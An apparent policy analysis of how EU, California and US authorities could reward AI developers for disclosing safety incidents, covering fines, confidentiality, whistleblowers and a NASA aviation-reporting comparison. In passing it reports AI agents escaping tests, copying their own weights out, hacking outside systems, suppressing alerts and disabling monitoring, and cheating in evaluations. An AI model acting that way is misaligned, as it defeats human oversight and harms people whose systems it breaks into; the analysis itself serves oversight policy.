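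In the guidelines, the AI Office promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach and expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, but it offers no reward for doing so. The European Commission also interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. This interpretation helps the Commission learn about escapes, but it also leaves fewer reports that developers could present as voluntary. That would hurt developers if the Commission adopted the data protection authorities' rule that compulsory reports earn no credit.

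According to the guidelines, the Commission will enforce the duties with fines from August 2026, taking into account "all relevant aspects mentioned in Article 101". Disclosure is not among them, which slightly weakens the prospect of leniency. The Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing may ease a developer's legal concerns about reporting, but it does not lower the fine.

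### Protection for what the developer hands over

The Commission learned from cartel cases that victims can use a leniency applicant's confession to sue for damages. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels* (2006), the 2006 notice introduced a procedure to protect companies' statements, along with a marker system like the American one. Mondaq's *European Commission adopts new leniency framework* explains that these measures were meant to keep the statements out of civil damages cases.

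The protection works by limiting who can obtain a copy. Under its notice, the European Commission (2006) allows access to the statements only on its own premises, normally once, and only after it has formally sent its objections to the companies. EUbusiness (2009) reports the Commission's position that nobody may disclose the statements or use them outside its own cartel proceedings. Victims can still sue, but they have to find other evidence.

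Regulation 2026/1755 has no equivalent for a developer's disclosure. Its rules on access to the file, which also cover volunteered documents, protect business secrets and other confidential information. But the Commission can release information that a company considers confidential if it finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company has a week to object, after which the Commission can overrule it by a reasoned decision. If the company doesn't mark its confidential passages when asked, the Commission may treat them as not confidential.

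An account of how a developer neglected its own safety tests may not be a business secret. The technical details of an escape probably are, but they aren't what a claimant's lawyer would most want. The cartel rules protect a leniency statement because it is a confession, whether or not it contains secrets.

The Regulation's confidentiality rules and the clause on volunteered documents apply only to information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. If a developer comes forward before anyone suspects it, no proceedings will be open when it sends its report. The AI Act's general duty of confidentiality should cover the report in the meantime, but the developer can't tell how the Commission will treat the report if a case follows.

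The Commission could protect leniency statements better without new legislation. Regulation 2026/1755 already lets it require that some or all documents be consulted only at its premises, but it decides this case by case, long after the developer has disclosed. It could issue a notice committing in advance to treat leniency statements this way. It could also write the protection into the Regulation, since Article 101 empowers it to adopt procedural safeguards, subject to a vote by a committee of member states. It is less certain that this power covers the reduction in the fine, which is a matter of substance rather than procedure.

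### AI systems built on a provider's own model

The July 2026 amendments created a second set of cases with different rules. They make the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act against AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is a typical example, since OpenAI makes both the product and the models behind it. Exceptions include systems provided by law enforcement authorities or financial institutions.

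For these systems, the new Article 75c applies Article 99(3) to (7) to the AI Office, with the necessary adaptations. The Office must therefore consider, as appropriate, whether the company disclosed the violation and how well it cooperated. The amendments did not change Article 101, which covers fines for violations involving the model itself. If OpenAI disclosed a violation involving ChatGPT as a product, the law would direct the AI Office to consider the disclosure, but it would not direct the Commission to do so if the violation involved the model inside ChatGPT.

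This makes the omission in Article 101 look a little more deliberate, because when the legislators amended the Act, they extended credit for disclosure to cases that the AI Office handles but not to models. But the amendments were a simplification package with specific targets, and their preamble gives no sign that anyone considered the question. The amendments also show that the legislators saw nothing improper in the AI Office giving credit for disclosure. It would be strange if the same officials had to ignore a disclosure because it concerned the model rather than the rest of the product.

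The system rules are better for a developer in two other ways. Article 75b lets the AI Office accept commitments to remedy any non-compliance, whereas Article 93(3) covers only systemic risks. Article 75b also lists only three grounds for reopening a case: a material change in the facts, a broken commitment, or incomplete or misleading information from the company. An honest attempt at a fix that fails is not one of them, although the AI Office might argue that the failure is a material change in the facts.

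For now, the credit covers little dangerous model behaviour. The rules for high-risk systems, which contain most of the duties on system providers, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A model that escapes from an internal test also isn't obviously part of any system on the market. Where one incident violates both the rules for models and the rules for systems, credit under only one set may be too little to encourage disclosure. If a developer faces fines of €100 million for its model and €100 million for its system, and disclosure halves the second, it pays €150 million instead of €200 million. With no other liabilities, it gains from disclosing only if the risk of being discovered otherwise exceeds 75%.

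The Commission could deal with this by publishing one notice for both kinds of case, with the same percentages and conditions. Its legal basis would be the wording of Article 99(7) for systems and the analogy with cartels for models. Adding disclosure to Article 101 would remove the remaining legal doubt. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to that change, but this may not take long, since they adopted the July amendments less than six months after the EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on the proposal.

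## California's attorney general under SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is freer to be lenient than the Commission, because only his office can sue for penalties under SB 53 and the law doesn't require it to. But the penalties are so small that waiving them would persuade few developers to disclose. The office also has much stronger powers under older laws, so a promise of leniency that didn't cover those laws would give developers very little protection.

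### What SB 53 punishes

Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it

- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, such as its safety framework or its summaries of risks from internal use;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework;
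- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that break these rules. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would therefore face no SB 53 penalty for what it did in 2026, and the attorney general would have nothing to waive under that law.

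California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for deliberate or repeated violations. Some summaries of SB 53 also mention a tier of up to $10 million, which probably comes from an earlier draft. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns.

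SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer reports an incident 30 days late, the attorney general might try to treat each day as a separate violation. The more natural reading is that one late report is one violation, because the law sets no daily penalty.

A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €10 billion is €300 million.

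With a 10% risk of discovery, a complete waiver of a $1 million penalty saves the developer $100,000 on average. Under the earlier condition for a complete waiver, disclosure pays only if the developer's other liabilities are below about $111,000. Lawyers' fees for a single lawsuit could exceed that. If the incident involved ten violations, the limit would rise to about $1.1 million, which is still low for a company whose model has damaged someone else's systems.

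Concealment can add violations. Suppose a developer ignored its framework, and a reportable incident followed. If it reports the incident on time, it faces at most $1 million for ignoring the framework. If it hides the incident and leaves it out of its next risk summary, it could face $3 million. With a 10% risk of discovery and no other liabilities, the attorney general would have to waive more than 70% of the framework penalty to make reporting worthwhile. If concealment added no violations, that figure would be more than 90%. The added penalties help a little, but few incidents serious enough to report will leave a developer with no other liabilities.

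These figures somewhat understate the value of leniency, because a company that avoids a lawsuit also avoids months of bad publicity. A public finding that it broke a safety law could drive away customers, even if the penalty was trivial. However, the attorney general can offer only to keep the case out of court, and the facts may come out anyway.

### Where an incident report goes

A developer sends its incident report to the Office of Emergency Services, so the first official to read it works for an agency that can't sue or seek penalties. The office got this role late in the legislative process. In a July 2025 version of the bill described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general ran the reporting system.

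The separation gives a developer limited protection. SB 53 lets either office pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It doesn't exclude the attorney general from those agencies, and the attorney general's power to pass reports on implies that the attorney general may have them. Before sharing a report, either office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but it need not consider whether the report will expose the developer to legal action.

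The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one by asking the state. Neither the exemption nor anything else in SB 53 stops the attorney general from relying on a report in court. The exemption also doesn't prevent someone who is suing the developer from asking a judge to order it to hand over its copy. The EU's cartel programme offers more protection, because the Commission keeps companies' confessions on its premises to make them hard to use in other lawsuits.

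The form may worry a cautious lawyer because a developer must give the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In some cases, that means stating that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt. SB 53 has no clause like the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It does let a developer file an amended report if it learns more later, which should help one that makes an honest mistake in the first two weeks.

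SB 53 protects developers' summaries of risks from internal use more tightly, requiring the emergency office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. Because so few companies train frontier models, readers may still be able to guess who was involved, particularly if there were only two or three incidents that year.

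A promise from the emergency office wouldn't bind the attorney general. The office's officials could tell a developer that an incident falls below the reporting threshold, as they did after the Hugging Face breach, but the attorney general could disagree and sue. The developer would have a sympathetic argument in court, though SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not a failure to report.

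### How the attorney general would find out

A developer that stays silent faces little routine checking. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The attorney general can subpoena documents once there is a reason to suspect a problem.

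*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law more favourably, as one that relies on companies to manage risks while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The guide also concludes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is close to ARI's view. Both assessments suggest that p, the risk of discovery, is fairly low for behaviour that harmed no one outside the company.

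Employees are the main exception. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

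An employee can go to the attorney general about an incident that the company has no duty to report, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general might therefore learn of an escape that injured nobody, even if the emergency office does not. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the final law left out contractors. Another California law protects other employees who report violations.

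This puts the attorney general in a better position to offer leniency than the emergency office. A developer deciding whether to disclose has to consider that one of its own safety staff may already have reported to the attorney general. The attorney general could increase that pressure by announcing that leniency is available only until a whistleblower's report arrives. But the company can't know whether one has arrived, so under a strict rule it couldn't be sure of leniency when it wants to disclose. Offering a smaller reduction in penalties after the first report would work better than offering none.

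### Ways to be lenient

The simplest way to be lenient is not to sue. The attorney general needs nobody's permission for this, and SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding. But a developer can't rely on it beforehand, and a decision not to sue doesn't clearly prevent a later lawsuit.

A firmer option is a written settlement in which the attorney general agrees not to seek a penalty for an incident if the developer repairs the problem and hands over its logs. The attorney general sues in the name of the People of the State of California, so a settlement in that name should also bind the next attorney general. The office could also file a lawsuit together with an agreed judgment for a judge to approve. Neither side could then get out of the terms without going back to court, but the judgment would be public, so customers and anyone considering a lawsuit could learn of the violation.

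If the case went to trial, a court would set the penalty according to the severity of the violation. SB 53 doesn't tell the court to give credit for disclosure. A judge might treat a violation as less severe because the developer's prompt warning limited the harm, or might accept a low penalty proposed by the attorney general. Neither is certain enough to help a company decide whether to disclose.

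Settlements and judgments are secure once a judge or the attorney general has signed them, but a developer can't negotiate one without first disclosing the incident. The attorney general's office needs to publish its leniency terms in advance if they are to influence a developer's decision to disclose.

At least one state attorney general offers leniency to cartel members. In its *Leniency Policy* (2019), the Ohio Attorney General's Office promises not to charge a qualifying business with a crime, seek civil penalties, or sue it except to enforce the conditions of leniency. It also promises not to seek to bar the business from public contracts or revoke its licence. The policy shows that a state enforcer can cover several of its own powers in a single document.

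California appears to have no equivalent leniency policy, even in antitrust, where one would be most likely. Morrison Foerster's *California Announces Intent to Criminally Prosecute Antitrust Violations* reports that in March 2024 the attorney general's office revived its criminal antitrust programme after more than 25 years without a prosecution. According to Chambers, it had still filed no criminal charges by 2025. Daily Journal's *California poised to raise the stakes for antitrust offenses* warned that a company confessing to the US Justice Department could also be admitting a state crime, with no protection from California unless the state granted leniency too. An AI developer that came forward would therefore have neither an AI policy nor an established antitrust programme to indicate how the office might treat it.

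The attorney general could publish a leniency policy for AI developers without new legislation, but making it fully binding would be hard because SB 53 gives the office no power to issue regulations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the office adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that provision, according to the Assembly committee. The policy would therefore be a statement of how the office intends to use its discretion.

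Californians elect their attorney general every four years, and a newly elected one could withdraw the policy. That would do little harm if it affected only future disclosures, but it could hurt a developer that had disclosed under the old policy and not yet received a signed settlement. In the EU, such a developer could invoke the principle of legitimate expectations. California courts can also hold public bodies to their assurances, but they are reluctant to do so when it would defeat a policy that protects the public. An attorney general who campaigned on being tough with AI companies might be willing to deny the developer leniency and see whether the courts would intervene.

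Publishing a standard agreement with the policy would remove most of this risk. A developer's lawyer could call the office, say only that a client had an incident to disclose, and receive a signed copy before giving any details. The developer would then have a contract that a court might enforce, as one did in the Stolt-Nielsen case when it held the Antitrust Division to its written agreement.

The attorney general would be signing without knowing what had happened, so the agreement would need clear limits. It could exclude incidents that killed someone, and lapse if the developer lied or destroyed evidence. It should also cover only penalties, because giving up the power to stop a dangerous practice would put the public at risk, and a court might refuse to enforce an agreement that did so. These limits would make the agreement somewhat less attractive to developers, but the office would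 be more likely to keep it because it would be easier to defend after an ugly incident.

### Leverage beyond SB 53

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. An attorney general could therefore promise to waive the SB 53 penalty, keep that promise, and still sue over the same incident under a different law.

The most important of these is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit that Bonta filed against OpenAI in November 2026 relies on this law and on public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights that a community shares. The statutes cited in the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* do not include SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*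 (2026), the suit seeks

- $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations;
- court orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance.

The penalty of $2,500 per violation is even smaller than SB 53's, and it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million. A popular product could pass that number quickly if a court counted each customer who relied on a misleading safety claim as a separate violation. There is also no fixed limit on the profits a developer could have to surrender. Court orders could matter even more, because they can force a developer to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a payment.

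The Unfair Competition Law may also fill a gap in SB 53. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident violates SB 53 but faces no penalty under it. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and the attorney general could argue that the SB 53 violation qualifies as one. If courts agree, the office would have penalties it could waive for smaller developers too.

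Suppose an incident could cost a developer $1 million under SB 53, $30 million under consumer protection law, and $2 million in private claims, and has a 10% chance of being discovered if the developer stays silent. If the attorney general waives only the SB 53 penalty, disclosing saves the developer $100,000 on average but adds $28.8 million in expected liability. If the attorney general waives both public claims, disclosing saves $3.1 million and adds $1.8 million. The office can therefore make disclosure worthwhile, but only if its offer also covers consumer protection law, which carries the larger penalties.

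The attorney general would probably not want to waive restitution, because it goes to the people who lost money. Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), for example, names five AI developers as defendants. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalties, but that doesn't obviously prevent a private group from citing a violation of SB 53 when it asks for an injunction.

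The attorney general has further leverage over OpenAI. Bonta helped clear the company's restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI neglected that review, the attorney general might have a claim even if no incident met SB 53's thresholds. If he offered OpenAI leniency, he would need to specify whether it covered breaches of this agreement.

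The restructuring agreement also shows that the office can negotiate binding safety terms with a developer before an incident occurs. The attorney general could offer every large frontier developer a similar contract, in which the company promises fuller reports than SB 53 requires, including near misses, and the office promises not to seek penalties over what those reports reveal. There are few enough of these developers to make this practical. But OpenAI had an unusual reason to agree in 2025, since it wanted clearance for its restructuring. The promise of leniency alone would have to persuade other developers.

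### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how small the penalty under SB 53 alone could be. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. If the attorney general sued and won, a court that treated the release as one violation could impose at most $1 million. The penalty might well be lower, because it depends on severity, and the complaint concerned missing safeguards rather than any harm the model had done.

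By early December 2026 the attorney general had not publicly brought a case over that release or announced a suit for SB 53 penalties over any other matter. Investigations can stay private for a long time, so this doesn't show that the office considers SB 53 unimportant. It may instead prefer to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers more conduct and offers better remedies. SB 53 can still affect those cases because it produces published frameworks and risk reports that lawyers can compare with a company's conduct.

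The November suit also suggests how the office treats what a developer tells it. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited two documents that OpenAI had released. In the first, the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The second, a research report, found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

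Part of the attorney general's complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled out one company for a challenge that every major developer had identified.

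If the attorney general's account is right, the company would have been in a stronger position if it had voluntarily disclosed all 80 incidents. A developer's lawyer might still advise silence, because the office has used the company's own reports as evidence against it and has never said how much credit a fuller account would have earned. The office could fix this without giving up the present case by announcing that, from a certain date, it will not seek penalties based on reports that meet its published standard.

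Other developers have reason to want such an announcement. In September Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each disclosed break-ins by their models that summer (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). According to Shopifreaks, he is also watching whether the industry complies with state law on antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. A narrow promise would not limit his powers under those laws.

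### New bills and the threat of federal override

To strengthen the law, Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. It would cap how much of their computing capacity the largest AI companies may use for recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). It would also require independent verification of monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, and the emergency office would adjust the limits every three months. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

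Verified monthly reports would greatly raise the risk of discovery, whether or not these bills amend SB 53 itself. If an outside verifier had a 40% chance of noticing a hidden incident, a developer with no other liabilities would need a penalty cut of just over 60% to come forward, rather than over 90%. The bills also give the Legislature an opportunity to write leniency into law. A clause that set the discount and the conditions would bind later attorneys general, which a policy can't reliably do. The published summaries of the bills mention no such clause, but the bills have only just reached the Legislature.

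Legislators will have other occasions to revise SB 53. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A lower revenue threshold for large developers could expose smaller ones to penalties they don't currently face, which would give them a reason to want leniency.

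The federal government could weaken all of this. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation of AI. In November 2025 a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The next month Bonta opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026, and Ziosi notes that it had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

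The prospect of a federal override can discourage disclosure even if Congress never passes one. A developer that discloses faces the penalty immediately, but if it stays silent, Congress may abolish the penalty before anyone discovers the violation. Suppose the developer puts the chance of that at 40%. With a 10% risk of discovery and no other liabilities, the expected cost of silence falls from 10% of the penalty to 6%, so the attorney general would have to waive more than 94% of the penalty to make disclosure the cheaper option. An override that applied only to future violations would not have this effect, but a developer can't know how Congress would draft one.

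A federal law that preempted AI-specific state statutes might leave general consumer protection law in place, and the attorney general would then keep the stronger of the two sets of powers. This is another reason for any promise of leniency to cover the incident rather than only penalties under SB 53. A promise "not to seek penalties under SB 53" could become worthless if that law were preempted, while a promise not to seek penalties over a particular escape would keep its value as long as any state law could be used to punish the escape.

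SB 53 also lets the emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow that standard, and then does so, counts as having met California's reporting duty, even if the standard doesn't require any report to the state. This is a safe harbour in the strict sense, but it wouldn't excuse a developer that had ignored its own framework, and failing to meet the federal standard would itself violate SB 53. Because a guidance document is enough, a federal body with no power to impose penalties could in principle write the rules that protect a developer from a California penalty.

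## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which cannot fine

CAISI would be well placed to write a federal guidance document that California could accept in place of its own reporting rules. It already has testing agreements with five leading developers, some of which have let it examine unreleased models. But it can't impose penalties, so it would have to offer developers something other than leniency in return for disclosure.

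### Mandate and agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

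NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and evaluates models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list doesn't mention models deceiving their overseers, but it gives only examples, and CAISI has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

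Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do.

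This mandate does not let CAISI punish a developer or bind the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state. A CAISI official who told a developer that nobody would prosecute would be guessing, and American courts very rarely hold the federal government to an assurance that an official had no power to give.

Even CAISI's own commitments have depended on who was in office. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Roll Call describes a bill that would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a future commerce secretary to close or reshape it. The bill would still limit the centre to guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations.

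### What CAISI can offer instead

A developer whose agent escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software might want help more than leniency. CAISI could try to reproduce the escape, check whether the proposed fix works, and compare the model with others it has tested. It could do some of this in classified settings, using knowledge about cyberattacks or weapons that a private company can't obtain. It could then warn other developers and agencies without naming the developer, though they might guess which one it was.

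CAISI has begun preparing for this kind of work. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) cited the federal AI Action Plan, which asks NIST and CAISI to work with industry to include AI in standards and frameworks for incident response. CAISI has since issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another presentation at the workshop, distinguished information sharing, a continuing exchange meant for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. CAISI is well suited to information sharing, but confiding in it does not fulfil a developer's duty to report to California or the AI Office.

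CAISI might also have some influence with the European Commission. Its mandate includes guarding American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so a developer might tell CAISI about an incident in the hope that it would argue the company's case to the Commission. That would be an awkward role for a body holding evidence of what went wrong, and the Commission could ignore CAISI's arguments.

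Whether these benefits are enough depends on where the information goes next. CAISI's own F is zero, so everything the developer could owe falls under L, its other liabilities. Let s be the chance that a disclosure to CAISI brings the matter to an enforcer or claimant who would not otherwise have learned of it, and let B be the value of CAISI's help. Telling CAISI pays when

B > (1 − p)sL.

The right side is the extra liability the developer expects from talking to the center. If L is $120 million, p is 10% and s is 5%, it comes to $5.4 million. If s is only 1%, it falls to about $1.1 million. A repair that let a large developer release a model a few days sooner could be worth more than either sum, but the developer can often find the repair without help. When it can, B is small, and the developer will talk only if it is almost certain that the information will stay with the center.

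### Who else could learn what a developer tells CAISI

The law protects a developer's confidences fairly well against the public and much less well against the rest of the government.

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. CAISI can give that assurance in writing. A journalist who requested a developer's account of a model's escape would probably receive little, though the developer might have to argue that an admission about skipped safety tests counts as "commercial" information.

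Information is better protected under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint work with companies. The statute forbids the laboratory to disclose a partner's confidential commercial information and lets it keep results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. The EU's limitation period can run to ten years, so CAISI's own findings about an escape could lose that protection while the Commission could still fine the developer.

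It isn't clear that the leading developers have this protection. NIST lists a cooperative research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit, but NIST's May announcement does not give the legal form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In 2024 NIST called the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, which would not by themselves bring the statute's protection, though the renegotiated versions may differ. A developer's lawyer should settle this before anyone describes an incident.

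None of these rules clearly stops CAISI from sharing information with other federal agencies. Evaluators from across the government can take part in its tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Sharing makes early warning possible, but each additional reader raises s. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the president direct other departments to give the commission their records on a company. A federal prosecutor could obtain the records with a grand jury subpoena, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to requests from Congress.

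CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI models that agencies may buy. A developer might fear that admitting a problem with one model would lose it a contract for another. Losing a contract could cost far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

A state attorney general would find it hard to force a federal agency to hand over its files, but can subpoena the developer. Confidentiality covers the report but not the events it describes, so the developer's logs and its employees' testimony can still be used as evidence. If the developer gives CAISI a memo from its lawyers, it may lose the right to withhold that memo from people who sue it. The developer also can't safely give CAISI a partial account, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

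### The aviation counterexample

American aviation seems to show that a body that cannot impose penalties can still run a leniency scheme. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend, but United had warned only its own pilots.

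The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, to receive the reports instead. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can now describe the mistake to NASA on a form with a detachable identification strip. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it. They remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

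NASA supplies the confidentiality, and the FAA supplies the leniency. A federal regulation, section 91.25 of the aviation rules, bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. In Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA goes further. Even if it discovers a violation by other means, it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that

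- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence or qualifications;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA normally never learns who filed the other reports. The waiver matters if the FAA catches a pilot some other way, perhaps through radar data, and the pilot produces the strip NASA stamped. The FAA can still record a violation, but it doesn't impose the sanction. If the FAA withdrew the waiver, NASA could still stamp strips, but they would no longer protect anyone's licence.

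Separating the recipient from the regulator does make the regulator's promise go further. With no other liabilities and a 10% risk of discovery, a developer that must disclose to the authority that can fine it needs a cut of more than 90%. Now suppose it discloses to a separate body, and the regulator promises the same cut however it learns of the violation. Disclosure then pays when

(1 − r)(p + (1 − p)s) < p.

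With s at 5%, the developer's total risk of facing the regulator rises from 10% to only 14.5%, so a cut of just over 31% in the fine is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. With perfect confidentiality, any cut would be enough.

Frontier AI developers would find it harder to get this protection. NASA hides each pilot among many others, but a detailed account of an advanced model's escape could identify its developer even if it didn't name the company. The FAA's conditions also suit a pilot's momentary lapse better than a company's decisions. A developer may have deliberately skipped the test that would have revealed the danger, even though it never intended its model to escape. A five-year exclusion after one violation would soon shut out large companies with many models, which probably have the most to report.

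The FAA has a separate scheme for companies, with no intermediary. If an airline discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the conduct at once, and agrees on a lasting fix, the agency closes the matter without a civil penalty. Southwest Airlines used this scheme in 2007 after flying 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks, but it kept flying them after telling the FAA. The local FAA office still accepted the disclosure. After a congressional investigation, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. A company may find it easier than a pilot to use a disclosure as cover for continuing a violation.

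An AI version of the NASA scheme would need an enforcer to fill the FAA's role, which no federal agency has for frontier models. California's attorney general could fill it for state penalties by promising to waive them for any developer that produced a dated receipt from CAISI. The Commission could do the same for its fines if its powers allow leniency. CAISI would need a rule against passing on a developer's identity, with exceptions for urgent danger and for incidents that had already caused serious harm.

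Congress could also protect the reports themselves. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, federal and state authorities generally may not punish a company on the basis of information they obtained solely through its report to the national cybersecurity agency. People who sue the company can't use the report as evidence either. A similar clause for AI incidents would reduce the legal risk of reporting without requiring each enforcer's consent. An enforcer that discovered the facts independently could still seek the full penalty, so the clause would not replace a promise of leniency.

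### Whether developers tell CAISI more because it can't punish them

There is some evidence that developers are more open with an agency that cannot fine them. By May 2026 they had given CAISI access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. The larger providers were more hesitant with the AI Office that spring, when they knew fines were coming.

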